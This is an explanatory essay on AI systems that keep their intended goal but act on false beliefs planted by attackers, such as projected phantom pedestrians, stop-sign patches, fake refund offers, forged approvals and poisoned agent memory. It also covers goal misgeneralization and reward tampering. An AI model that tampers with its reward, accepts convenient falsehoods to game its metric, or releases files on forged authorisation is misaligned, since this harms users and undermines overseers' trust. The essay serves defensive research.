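# AI systems with the right goal and planted false beliefs

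## Goals, beliefs and skill, and two familiar ways for an AI system to fail

An AI system can pursue the goal its designers intended, keep all its skill, and still do harm because of a *planted belief*, a false representation of the world that an adversary has caused it to hold or act on. The subject lies between computer security and AI alignment. Security researchers study how attackers fool sensors, image classifiers and, more recently, chatbots with access to documents and tools. Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and one of their main accounts of failure distinguishes systems that have lost their skill from systems that have lost their goal.

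In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues projected an image of a pedestrian onto the road in front of a Tesla running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, and the car braked. They call such an image a phantom, a picture without depth that a driver-assistance system mistakes for a solid object. Braking would have been the right thing to do if the pedestrian had been real.

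A needless stop can be dangerous. In an interview for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), a Tesla user described the car braking from 80 to about 40 miles per hour on a clear interstate and nearly being hit by the traffic behind. As far as anyone knows, that was an ordinary false alarm, but an attacker with a projector would be trying to cause one deliberately.

### Goal, belief, skill and policy

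The car's *goal* is roughly to reach its destination without hitting anyone. Its *beliefs* are whatever it represents as true of the road, including "pedestrian ahead". Calling these beliefs doesn't imply that the car is conscious. Its *skill*, or capability, is its ability to find and carry out actions that serve the goal if the beliefs are right. A *policy* is the rule that determines what a system does given the information it receives.

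The standard rule for combining goals and beliefs is to choose the action with the highest expected value. For each action *a*, take every state *s* the world might be in, multiply the value of doing *a* in that state by the probability the agent gives the state, and add up:

EV(*a*) = Σₛ P(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*)

Here P represents the beliefs and U the goal. To illustrate an attack with invented numbers, suppose hitting a pedestrian carries a penalty of 1,000. A hard stop carries a penalty of 1 whether or not anyone is in the road, because the car might be hit from behind. Driving on along an empty road carries no penalty. If the car puts the probability of a pedestrian at 0.9, driving on has an expected penalty of 900 and braking a penalty of 1, so it brakes. The projector has changed P but not U. With the correct probability of zero, the same car would drive on.

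With those numbers, the car brakes at any probability above one in a thousand. A real car need not do this calculation explicitly, but the low threshold fits what Nassi and colleagues suspect about Tesla. They think it may follow a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car treats a projected figure as real even though its radar and ultrasonic sensors detect nothing. If they are right, a cautious goal makes the car easier to trick into stopping.

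Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalise these ideas in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They draw the environment as a graph of causes and effects that includes the agent's decisions and a utility, which scores the outcome. They represent the agent's beliefs as a causal model of the world. They define an agent as a map from changes in the environment to policies, and call it robustly capable if the policy it produces after any such change maximises expected utility.

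Friedl and colleagues' running example is a system that answers questions about the weather from one station's reports. The station's wind gauge jams and then always shows "no wind". An agent that learns of the jam, and whose score depends on the actual weather, stops repeating the gauge and works out the likely wind from the other measurements or from its prior expectations. This requires the agent to know about the jam, and under their definition it receives the change in the environment as an input. An agent with the same goal and the same powers of inference that wasn't told about the jam would keep reporting no wind. If a saboteur had caused the false reading, that agent's false belief would be a planted one.

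### Attackers, agents and documents

An *adversarial input* is an input that someone has designed to make a system err. Many are made by slightly changing the pixels of an image after the camera has captured it. A phantom is introduced before the camera captures the image. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), a projector casts false lane lines onto a track, and the camera, working correctly, records them as part of the scene.

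A *threat model* describes what an attacker can reach, what they know and what they want. In the phantom pedestrian attack, the attacker can reach the road surface or a nearby digital billboard, knows nothing about how the car's software works, and wants the car to react to something that isn't there. Nassi and colleagues estimate that the equipment costs a few hundred dollars. An attack that caused the same braking but required the manufacturer's source code would be a different sort of danger.

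An *agent* is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, from a video game player to a language model that reads email, operates other software and works through a task over many steps. Many language-model systems also use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents in response to a question and gives the model the passages it finds. The model then answers from those passages as well as from its training. Anyone who can add a document to the collection can therefore put a claim in front of the model, and a forged invoice may mislead an AI office assistant as the projection misled the car.

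### Capability failure and goal failure

Alignment researchers had a different worry, which involved no attacker. A system trained in one range of situations has to act in another, or "out of distribution". Mikulik's *2-D Robustness* (2019) considers this problem for trained systems that themselves search for ways to reach an objective. Such a system may simply break, or it may competently pursue an objective other than the one its training selected for. Mikulik therefore proposed that robustness has two axes, "something like" capabilities and alignment, and concluded that it would be better for some systems to be totally confused in a new situation than to pursue the wrong objective competently. The note offers no way to measure the two axes separately, as Mikulik acknowledges.

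Two later papers supplied definitions and experiments. One, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), studied reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. It defines *goal misgeneralization* as an agent keeping its capabilities in a new environment but pursuing the wrong goal there.

Their best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and scores only by reaching a coin, which earns 10 points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The experimenters then moved it to random places. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin throughout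 training, and the agent had learned to go right. When the experimenters made the end wall permeable, agents that reached it ran through it in all 114 trials, so they were not aiming for the wall either.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated the result in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Their agent scored almost the same when they made the coin invisible, which suggests that the agent touched the coin only by accident. The original comparison was a little less stark, because those agents missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. The problem was easy to reduce, at least in this game. Langosco and colleagues found that agents went for the coin far more reliably once just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place.

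In a capability failure, an agent in CoinRun may instead die or get stuck, reaching neither the coin nor the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues illustrate this in the slides for their conference talk by changing the contrast of the picture the agent receives.

Shah and colleagues draw the same comparison in a three-dimensional world where an agent must visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know at first. In training, a partner often shows it the right order. If they flip the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map and does nothing coherent, which they count as a capability failure. If they leave the view alone and replace the partner with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent follows it skilfully and collects penalties, even though it can observe them. They count this as goal misgeneralization.

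Langosco and colleagues separate the two failures formally by comparing two explanations of the path τ that a policy takes. p_agt(τ) is the probability of that path if the policy was pursuing some reward, averaged over the rewards it might have been pursuing. p_dev(τ) is the probability of the path if it came from a device, meaning a policy with no aim, averaged over possible devices. Goal misgeneralization then means low reward together with p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average. In a small grid world, they calculated a 0.9999 probability of being an agent for a policy that walked reliably to the place where the goal used to be, and 0.0674 for a policy that had memorised one route and got lost when the starting point moved. They concede that the calculation soon becomes intractable in anything large.

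Shah and colleagues also require the system to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, in the sense that a little tuning would get it to perform well. If it is not, they argue, the case is a capability failure. Their definition, unlike the earlier one, does not require reinforcement learning, and other writers now apply the idea to language models. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of fine-tuning that rewards answers for appearing correct, where a small gap between the intended and the learned objective can affect many later actions before anyone notices.

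Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) give a more recent, statistical version of this division in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They asked a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into squared bias, which recurs, and variance, which changes from run to run. They interpret bias as a sign that a system consistently pursues the wrong objective, and variance as a sign of incoherence. In the models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, variance made up a larger share of the error as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

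### What the division leaves out

The braking car does not clearly fit either kind of failure. Like the agents in the two capability failures above, it received corrupted observations, in its case a phantom rather than a changed contrast or an inverted view. But those agents got stuck because they no longer had a usable picture of their surroundings, while the car had a clear but false picture and braked, as it should have if the picture had been true.

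A test with a real vehicle in fully autonomous mode is a clearer example than the Tesla. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) reports that six mirrors produced a phantom obstacle in the data from the car's LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The planning software consistently treated the phantom as a real threat. The car stopped at once when the phantom appeared close by. When the mirrors were set at another angle and the phantom appeared earlier, the car slowed briefly and then stopped. The planner was probably working properly, since it adjusted its braking to the distance of the obstacle.

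Langosco and colleagues say that capabilities correspond roughly to an understanding of how the environment works, and goals to the reward. The car understood correctly that brakes slow cars and that cars can injure pedestrians, and its reward was also right. Its mistake was about the state of the road at that moment, which falls under neither capabilities nor goals in this sense.

The formal tests also misclassify deceived systems, and their results differ from the analogy's. Suppose an attacker convinces a delivery robot that its depot has moved, and the robot drives efficiently to an empty lot. It earns low reward but its path looks goal-directed, so the comparison of p_agt with p_dev would class the failure as goal misgeneralization. Hägele and colleagues' split would probably give a similar result. A forged document that misleads a model on every run produces the same error each time,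 which they measure as bias and interpret as misalignment. So a deceived system can count as incompetent under one test and misaligned under another, even though its designers would find nothing wrong with its skill or its goal.

The difficulty of telling the two kinds of failure apart came up early, in the comments on *2-D Robustness*. One reader gave an image that fools a classifier as an example of a pure capability failure. Another asked why it was not an objective failure, if the objective was to classify pandas accurately, and the thread did not fully settle the question. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) encounters the same difficulty with agents that set themselves intermediate targets and sometimes hold delusions about which targets they can reach. It argues that reducing these delusions would reduce both capability failures and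 goal failures. Nobody planted the delusions, but the argument suggests that false belief is a separate cause that can contribute to either kind of failure.

Broader classifications of AI risk can include this case, but they don't quite name it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, divides the risks of very capable AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrates on the first two. Its strategy against misuse is to keep hostile people away from dangerous capabilities. That doesn't cover someone who fools a car by projecting a figure onto the road, because that person never gains access to the car's capabilities. The "mistakes" category fits better, although here an adversary caused the mistake deliberately.

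Langosco et al. and Shah et al. both argue that goal failures can be worse than capability failures, because a competent system can do more damage than a confused one. A deceived system is also competent, and an adversary has chosen some of the beliefs it acts on. Unlike the agent that ran past the coin, it still has the goal its designers gave it. How dangerous is such a system?

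## What counts as skilled action on a planted belief

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. The man mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it. The example comes from the essay *Internal and external reasons*, which Finlay (2009) dates to 1979 in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*. Williams finds it odd to say that the man has a reason to drink the stuff, since he only thinks he has one. But his wish for gin and his belief about the bottle explain what he does, and the explanation would take the same form if the belief were true. So Williams writes that the man acts rationally "relative to his false belief".

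Williams also separates two desires in the example. The man wants to drink what is in this bottle only because of the false belief, but he would still want to drink gin if he learned the truth. Similarly, the car that braked for a projected pedestrian aimed to stop at that spot only because of the projection, while its aim of not hitting anyone came from its designers and didn't depend on the projection. A deceived system nearly always picks up some bad short-term aims, so "intact goal" has to refer to the aim they serve.

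### Four conditions

Williams doesn't say how the petrol got into the bottle. If somebody put it there to poison the man, his case has the same structure as the AI cases. A system acts skilfully on a planted belief if:

1. its goal is intact;
2. a belief that matters to its choice is false;
3. an adversary caused it to hold or act on that belief;
4. its action would serve the goal if the belief were true.

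Harm is not one of the conditions, because a deceived system may cause none by luck. The last condition also doesn't require the best possible action. A car that brakes a little late for a pedestrian who isn't there still meets it, because braking late would have helped if the pedestrian had been real.

It can be hard to say which parts of a language-model agent are its beliefs. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) gives a rough answer by applying the belief-desire-intention model, an older scheme for designing software agents, to agents built on generative models. The agent's beliefs are its memory and its record of the world, its desires are its goals and constraints, and its intentions are its plans and queued tool calls. Under this scheme, slipping a false entry into the memory changes a belief, while rewriting the goal description changes a desire. In practice, a language model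 reads all of this as text, often in a single stretch, which is one reason attacks on beliefs and attacks on desires are easy to confuse.

### The correction test

The working criterion for the category is the *correction test*. If changing only the false belief stops the harmful behaviour, the harm depended on that belief.

The idea is much older than AI. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume allows only two ways in which a desire can be unreasonable. A person may suppose that something exists when it doesn't, or may choose means that won't work because they have misjudged causes and effects. In both cases Hume blames the judgement, not the desire, and he expects the desire to stop as soon as the person discovers the mistake. For example, he might long for a fruit he thinks tastes excellent, but only until someone convinces him that it doesn't. An attacker can exploit either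 mistake. The phantom pedestrian is an example of the first, and a fraudulent refund offer is an example of the second, because it misleads the victim about what a payment will achieve.

The CoinRun agents from the goal misgeneralization experiments show what failing the test would look like. An agent that wanted the coin but falsely believed it was at the end of the level would go to the coin's true position if given it. The actual agents mostly ran past the coin even though it was on the screen, so a false belief about its position was not responsible.

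*Where Reliability Lives* (2026) comes close to running the test directly. It reports that one false statement led artificial actors to perform roughly 900 futile acts per run when the experimenters had declared its source trustworthy, and none when they had declared the source untrustworthy.

The test takes some care, because telling a system the truth doesn't always correct its belief. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026), the attack writes into an agent's stored profile that the other party is not human. The agent kept relying on that entry even when later prompts mentioned real humans. Because the belief was never corrected, the agent's unchanged behaviour is not evidence of a bad goal. A fair test would delete the entry and then see whether the behaviour changes.

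Plans cause a similar problem. Agents in the belief-desire-intention tradition stick to a plan through minor changes, because constant replanning would make them erratic. Such an agent may keep following its old plan for a while after its belief has changed, until something prompts it to reconsider.

Passing the test shows that the harm depended on the false belief, but it doesn't prove that the goal was good. A robot built to burgle houses, if falsely told that a house was empty, would also call off the job when it learned that the owner was home. Showing that the goal is intact requires separate evidence, which behaviour alone may not provide.

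### Taking away one condition at a time

If the system's goal is not intact, the result is a goal failure. This can happen with no attacker, as in CoinRun, or through an attack on the goal itself. *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) uses a running example in which a team of agents responds to computer intrusions. Someone tampers with the repair agent, which then starts to put restoring service above the company's rules on containing the intrusion and preserving evidence. The agent may understand the intrusion perfectly well, and correcting its facts would not fix its priorities.

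If every relevant belief is true and the action serves the goal given those beliefs, then the action serves the goal, and any harm that follows is bad luck from a reasonable risk. An attacker who misleads a system using only true statements, by leaving out the inconvenient ones, still plants a false belief, because the omissions give the system a false overall impression.

If no adversary planted the falsehood, there are two possibilities, depending on where it came from. The system may have produced it, which makes the failure an ordinary error or a *hallucination*, a false statement that a language model generates without any basis. Abuadbba and colleagues describe an agent that asserts the cause of an incident without evidence, stores the claim in memory and later treats it as confirmed. They also recount a July 2025 report that Google's coding assistant Gemini CLI caused a severe loss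 of files. The assistant misread a failed attempt to create a directory and then removed files, presumably as if the directory existed. That step may have been reasonable if the directory had existed, but nobody had deceived the assistant.

The falsehood may instead be accidental misinformation, which comes from someone outside who meant no harm. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) ranks false documents by how far their writers intended to deceive. Rumours are false by accident. Satire is false on purpose but isn't meant to fool anyone. Disinformation is meant to fool people, and "botbait" is disinformation written for AI agents, such as fake listings on online marketplaces that warn human buyers to stay away. An agent that believes a satirical article has been misinformed by accident, but one that believes disinformation written for people has a planted belief, even if the writer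 never thought about AI.

A rumour and a piece of botbait can leave an agent in the same state, and the correction test treats them alike. The adversary still matters, because someone who plants botbait can choose when to do it and can change it to get past a new filter. Schlichtkrull also suspects that botbait will become more common, partly because people may feel fewer qualms about cheating a machine.

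*AI Deception* (2025), which is mainly about AI systems that deceive others, defines deception more strictly. The deceiver must send a signal, the receiver must act rationally on the resulting false belief, and the falsehood must systematically benefit the deceiver. The requirement of rational action matches the last of the four conditions above, but none of them requires the deceiver to benefit. A vandal who projected a pedestrian onto a road and gained nothing from it would still have planted a belief.

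If a system holds a planted belief but fails to act sensibly on it, that is a capability failure. The delivery robot that was misled about its depot would show this kind of failure if it drove in circles instead of heading for the empty lot. Driving in circles wouldn't get it to a depot at any address, so telling it the right one might not help.

### Orders inserted into text

*Prompt injection* is an attack in which someone places instructions where a language model will read them, hoping the model will follow them. The instructions can be in a document, a web page or a message from the user. Prompt injections and planted beliefs often reach a model in the same way, but a pair of examples from Schlichtkrull shows the difference. An agent is looking for airline tickets, and a website offers them for £100. In one version, the site tells the agent to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper.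 In the other, it promises to refund 90% of the price after three days.

The refund offer makes a claim about the price without telling the agent to do anything. If the claim were true, the ticket would cost £10 after the refund, and an agent looking for the cheapest fare would be right to buy it. If it is a lie, the agent loses £100 even though it pursued its goal correctly. The agent buys the ticket because its goal is to find a cheap one, so Schlichtkrull's introduction of such attacks as another way to change an agent's goal seems to misdescribe this case.

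Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*. They use "attribution confusion" for an agent that mistakes instructions in an email for its user's, and "judgment manipulation" for text that sways an agent's assessment without ordering anything. In their example of judgment manipulation, a scientific paper includes the claim that leading experts regard it as the best work in its field, which leads an AI reviewer to score it too highly.

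The remedies differ accordingly. CaMeL, one of the defences that Qu and colleagues assess, uses only the user's request to determine which tools an agent should call, so text in a document can't add a call. They say it fully enforces instruction integrity, their term for the requirement that every action trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user. It doesn't stop the reviewer from believing the boast, because writing a review, even a favourable one, is an action the user asked for.

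Their formal rule for judgment doesn't fully cover planted beliefs either. They write *q* for the user's request, *d* for the outside data the agent has to read, *δ* for what an attacker adds to the data, and *J* for the agent's decision. They then require that

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

for every addition that is irrelevant to the task, meaning that it doesn't change the answer a correct reasoner would give. The boast in the paper is irrelevant in this sense, since it doesn't alter the science. But a false refund offer is highly relevant to someone who is comparing prices, and a correct reasoner with nothing else to go on might well change their answer. The rule only applies clearly to the refund if "correct reasoner" means someone who already knows that the offer is false, and the agent is not in that position.

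An injected order can also involve a kind of false belief about who wrote it. To apply the correction test, we tell the agent that the order came from a stranger's website and not from its user. If the agent stops obeying, it had been trying to serve its user and was wrong about the author. If it knows where the order came from and obeys anyway, the problem is what it accepts as an order, which better information won't fix.

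### Corrupted rewards

A system that learns from reward can also go wrong because the reward signal is false. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, write Ṙ(*s*) for the true reward in a state *s* and R̂(*s*) for the reward that the agent observes there. A corruption function *C* connects them:

R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s))

One of their examples is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In the shower it observes the maximum reward of 1, whatever the true reward is.

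This robot may have no false beliefs about the house. It may know that it is standing in the shower and that the floors are dirty, but its measure of how well it is doing is wrong. Everitt and colleagues consider two kinds of agent in this position, and the correction test separates them. One maximises the true reward it expects to receive and uses the observed reward as evidence, so it would leave if someone convinced it that the shower reading was spurious. For this agent, a tampered signal works much like a planted belief, except that the belief is about what is valuable rather than what is the case. The other maximises the observed reward and would stay, because there is no belief to correct.

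Even the better agent may be unable to work out the truth. Everitt and colleagues prove this by pairing every possible environment with a mirror image, in which each true reward *r*, on a scale from 0 to 1, becomes 1 − *r*, and the corruption function reverses the change before the agent sees it. The agent observes the same rewards in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards across the two add up to *t*, the number of steps, so a higher total in one means a lower total in the other. If the corruption can take any form, then, no agent can be sure of doing much better than the worst one. Its worst-case *regret*, the amount by which it falls short of the best policy in hindsight, is at least half the largest regret any policy could have. For example, a robot that leaves the shower to bake cakes can't rule out that the cake reward is the false one.

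### A forged authorisation

Some cases don't fit the four conditions neatly. Suppose an office assistant may send payroll files outside the company only with the owner's approval. An attacker forges a message giving that approval, and the assistant sends the files. An hour earlier it was protecting them, so its goal appears to have changed.

If the assistant's goal is to release files only with approval, that goal hasn't changed. The assistant is wrong about whether the owner has approved. The attack on agents' beliefs about humans works the same way. The agent follows a norm for dealing with people, and the attacker gets it to stop applying that norm by convincing it that no person is involved. The norm itself stays the same.

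One could use this reasoning to claim that almost any goal survived an attack. If an attacker rewrote an assistant's instructions, one could say that it "still wants to follow its instructions". Defining the goal before the attack avoids this problem. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) takes an agent's trusted purpose from the organisation's policies, the agent's role and the developer's configuration, in descending order of priority. It checks user requests against that purpose and doesn't let them change it. By this standard, the forged approval leaves the goal intact, but an attacker who rewrote the policy that the assistant follows would cause a goal failure.

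The company should therefore check who sent the message. Training the assistant to value confidentiality more would achieve little, because it already refuses to release files without approval. Abuadbba and colleagues consider an impostor posing as the agent that approves high-impact steps "especially dangerous", since approval is the last check before those steps happen.

### A hidden stop sign

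If an attacker covers a stop sign and a self-driving car drives through the junction, the car may have lacked a true belief rather than held a false one. Williams distinguishes ignorance from error, and says that a person can have a reason to act without knowing that they have it, if the unknown fact is relevant enough to what they are doing.

For a system that chooses by expected value, the difference is smaller than it looks, since having no idea that there is a sign amounts to giving the sign a very low probability. A car that treats a junction as uncontrolled whenever it detects no sign has a false belief about the junction. A car that detects that something is blocking its view and drives through anyway has a different problem, closer to recklessness. *Neither Layer Alone* (2026) similarly argues that a long-running software agent can work well while uncertain, but that something has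 gone wrong if it acts on partial information as though it were fully reliable.

Hiding something real from a system can do more damage than making it believe in something that isn't there. With the made-up penalties from the braking example, braking for a phantom pedestrian raises the car's penalty by 1, while driving on because a real pedestrian has been hidden raises it by 999.

Hiding a real object from a system is also harder to guard against than making it report one that isn't there. Another sensor can check a false report, but a missed object produces no report to check, so the designers need an independent source for what should be there, such as a map. The same problem arises outside vehicles. Abuadbba and colleagues describe logs from a compromised source that systematically omit signs of an intrusion, so that the agents reading them do too little.

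### A network with no identifiable beliefs

Some driving systems have used one neural network to turn camera images directly into steering commands. If marks on the road make such a network swerve, the network may represent the road as bending, or the marks may trigger the swerve without the network representing a bend at all. Until someone can say which, no one can tell whether the network has a false belief, or whether swerving would make sense if that belief were true.

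One response is to use "belief" more broadly. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines a belief state as any summary of past observations and actions that is enough to predict future ones. It can be an explicit set of probabilities or the internal state of a neural network with memory. But it may be impossible to interpret. One model might represent 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and another might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). An engineer who copied a correction from one model to the other would plant the error they were trying to remove.

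Cleaning the marks off the road would presumably stop the swerving, but it doesn't count as the correction test because it changes the input and not just a belief, and it would also fix an ordinary malfunction. Finding a readable belief, such as "road bends left", matters in practice because engineers can compare it with a map or another sensor. Without one, they can retrain the network or limit how sharply it may steer, neither of which requires knowing what it believed.

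### A convenient falsehood

The last difficult case is a system that believes a lie too easily because the lie suits it. For example, an agent might handle security alerts and earn its reward by closing them quickly. An attacker poisons its memory with the claim that one type of alert is always harmless, an example from Abuadbba and colleagues. The agent accepts the claim at once and closes the alerts. If it would have demanded evidence for the opposite claim, its goal may be to close alerts rather than to keep the network secure.

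Reinforcement learning has a version of this problem that involves no attacker. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) lists three ways for an agent to tamper with its reward: it can rewrite the code that calculates the reward, influence the people whose feedback trains the reward model, or manipulate the inputs to the calculation, for example by feeding in a false report of success. In the case of the alerts, an outsider supplies the false report and the agent has an incentive not to question it.

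One test is to plant an inconvenient lie with evidence as good as that for the convenient one. An agent that believes both is merely gullible, and gullibility seems to be common. Schlichtkrull gave 19 language models 60 invented scenarios in which a search had turned up a misleading document, and asked whether it belonged in a summary for the user. On average, the models chose to include 88.6% of the documents. Claude Sonnet 4, the most careful, included 61.7%. Adding a sentence that refuted the document helped, though often not enough. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 90% to 45% with the refutation, and to 6.7% with an added warning about the source. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and including a document in a summary is not quite the same as believing it.

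In several model families, the smaller models were harder to fool. Schlichtkrull suggests that judging whether to trust something is a separate ability from reasoning. If so, a gullible system can still meet all four conditions, because it acts skilfully on whatever it accepts. Better fact-checking is a reasonable remedy in that case. For the agent that prefers convenient lies, the designers would have to change what they reward, because fact-checking deals with one lie at a time and leaves the agent's incentive to accept the next.

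### Belief integrity and goal integrity

Agent security researchers now have their own terms for some of these distinctions, based on the older idea of *integrity*, the protection of information from unauthorised change. The 4C framework of Abuadbba and colleagues divides the risks of agent systems into Core (the software and data an agent runs on), Connection (its dealings with other agents), Cognition and Compliance. They describe Cognition as "belief and goal integrity", meaning that an agent's beliefs about the world should stay grounded in reality and its objectives should stay aligned with the user's intentions.

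The threats listed under Cognition include "belief drift", in which an agent's picture of the world departs from reality, and "goal hijacking", in which an attacker changes its objective. Putting both in one layer shows that they are related, but it also groups problems that need different treatment. Belief drift covers both planted and accidental beliefs, because it can come from an attacker's corrupted inputs or from accidental errors in memory. Memory poisoning, one of the most direct ways to plant a belief, appears under Core instead. The framework is presented as conceptual and includes no measurements.

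In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, a review of 66 studies, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) separate goal integrity more cleanly from state and knowledge integrity. They define goal integrity as pursuing the authorised objective without adversarial redirection, and state and knowledge integrity as protecting observations, memory and retrieved knowledge from unauthorised modification. They note that corrupting either the goal or the state can lead otherwise correct reasoning to the wrong outcome, and that a single attack may violate several properties at once.

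Protecting information from unauthorised change does not make it true, however. A website owner who posts a false refund offer on their own site has changed nothing without permission. An agent that reads the offer and believes it has an accurate copy of the page and an untampered memory, but its belief is false. Someone relying on this definition could certify the agent's knowledge as sound even while the agent was paying the fraudster.

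*Neither Layer Alone* avoids this problem with "Agent Epistemic Integrity", which requires an agent's working state to be coherent, inspectable and correctable enough for the actions it takes. An agent could meet this requirement while holding a false belief, as long as it treated the belief with due caution and someone could find and fix it.

Finding a planted belief may be the hard part of correcting it. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) describes a document that an agent retrieves in a routine web search and that silently alters its long-term memory, with effects that appear weeks later in an unrelated task. By then the document may be gone, and whoever wants to correct the belief has to know which memory to look for. Chu also criticises existing surveys for using "adversarial inputs" to mean both documents that poison an agent's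 memory and small mathematical changes to a model's input, although memory poisoning should be defended against in the software that manages memory and input changes in the model itself.

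## Perception attacks on vehicles

Most self-driving software works in stages, and an attacker can introduce false information at more than one stage. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviews 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and divides the software into perception, planning and control. Perception turns camera images, LiDAR points and radar echoes into a list of objects, each with a position and a confidence score, and tracks them over time. Planning locates the car, predicts where everything else is going and chooses a path. Control turns the path into steering, acceleration and braking.

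A false object appears when the detector registers something that isn't there. A real object goes missing when the detector fails to register it or the tracker loses it. An attacker can falsify another vehicle's position by shifting the box that the tracker draws around it, so that the car places it in the wrong lane. An attacker can also falsify the car's estimate of its own position, usually by interfering with its satellite signal.

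Each stage of a driving system relies on the output of the one before, as Khan and colleagues point out. A planner typically receives a description such as "pedestrian, 45 metres ahead, confidence 0.9" rather than the camera image, and the description looks the same whether a person or a projector caused it. Tracking can make a false detection more convincing, because trackers tend to discard detections that appear for only a single frame. A phantom that passes this filter reaches the planner as a steady object with a speed and a direction.

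Once the false belief is in place, a better planner only carries out the mistake more skilfully. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second, about 34 miles per hour, when a phantom appears 45 metres ahead. Stopping just short of it takes a fairly gentle, steady deceleration of 15² / (2 × 45) = 2.5 metres per second squared. If the phantom appears at 15 metres, the car needs 7.5 metres per second squared, which is an emergency stop. In both cases the car brakes correctly for the distance, as the car in the mirror experiment seemed to do.

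### Altered signs

Traffic signs are a popular target because anyone can reach them. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues put printed patches on stop signs that made an object detector miss the sign. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) gives the method's original success rate as 63.5% against the detector it was designed for and 18.9% against other detectors. Zhao and colleagues (2019) and Jia and colleagues (2022) later reported success rates of 46.1% and 89.8%, respectively, against other detectors.

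These are mostly *component-level successes*, in which an attack fools one part of a vehicle tested in isolation. An attack achieves *system-level success* when it changes what the whole system does. Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three attacks and tried them on four commercial cars to test how far component-level success leads to system-level success. The cars were 2023 or 2024 models of four of these five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. The researchers agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four.

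The attackers in this threat model know nothing about the car's software, so they design their patches on publicly available detectors and hope that the effect carries over. The researchers set up stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs on an empty rooftop car park and drove towards them at 5 mph. They tested 30 combinations of attack, detector, sign and car, running each three times. An attack succeeded if the car failed to show the driver a stop sign before passing it, or a speed limit sign as it passed.

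Only two of the 30 combinations (6.7%) worked, compared with an average success rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Both worked in all three runs, and both hid stop signs from the same car. One used Eykholt's method, which had worked 18.9% of the time on academic detectors, so the car was much easier to fool than they were. Probably few of the 28 failures were due to bad luck, although an attack that works half the time would fail three runs in a row in one case out of eight.

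### Cars that remember signs

The researchers think memory may explain part of the gap. They showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, took the sign away, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. In every run, three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds. They stored both its type and its location, and kept them until they had passed that location. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for three seconds at most.

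This makes it harder to hide a sign, because a single clear glimpse during the approach is enough for the car to store it. It makes it easier to invent one, for the same reason. Suppose the approach contains *m* periods, each long enough for the car to store a sign, and the attack succeeds in each period with probability *x*. A hiding attack has to succeed every time, while an *appearing attack*, which makes the car detect a sign that isn't there, has to succeed only once:

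P(hiding works) = xᵐ

P(appearing works) = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With *x* at 0.5 and *m* at 5, hiding attacks work about 3% of the time and appearing attacks about 97%. Researchers had usually measured success by averaging over camera frames, which would score both attacks at 50%.

The full version of the measure lets the success rate vary with distance. Wang and colleagues used it to reassess the three hiding attacks, first on the detector each was designed to fool and then on six others.

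| Hiding attack | Intended detector, average over frames | Intended detector, with memory | Six other detectors, average over frames | Six other detectors, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt et al. (2018) | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao et al. (2019) | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia et al. (2022) | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Eykholt's patches fooled their intended detector almost every time from more than 20 metres away, but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres. A car that remembers the signs it detects would therefore usually have stored the sign before reaching it. Oddly, against cars with this kind of memory, two of the attacks succeed more often on unfamiliar detectors than on the ones they were designed for, possibly because a few of the unfamiliar detectors missed the sign at every distance, which greatly raises the average success rate.

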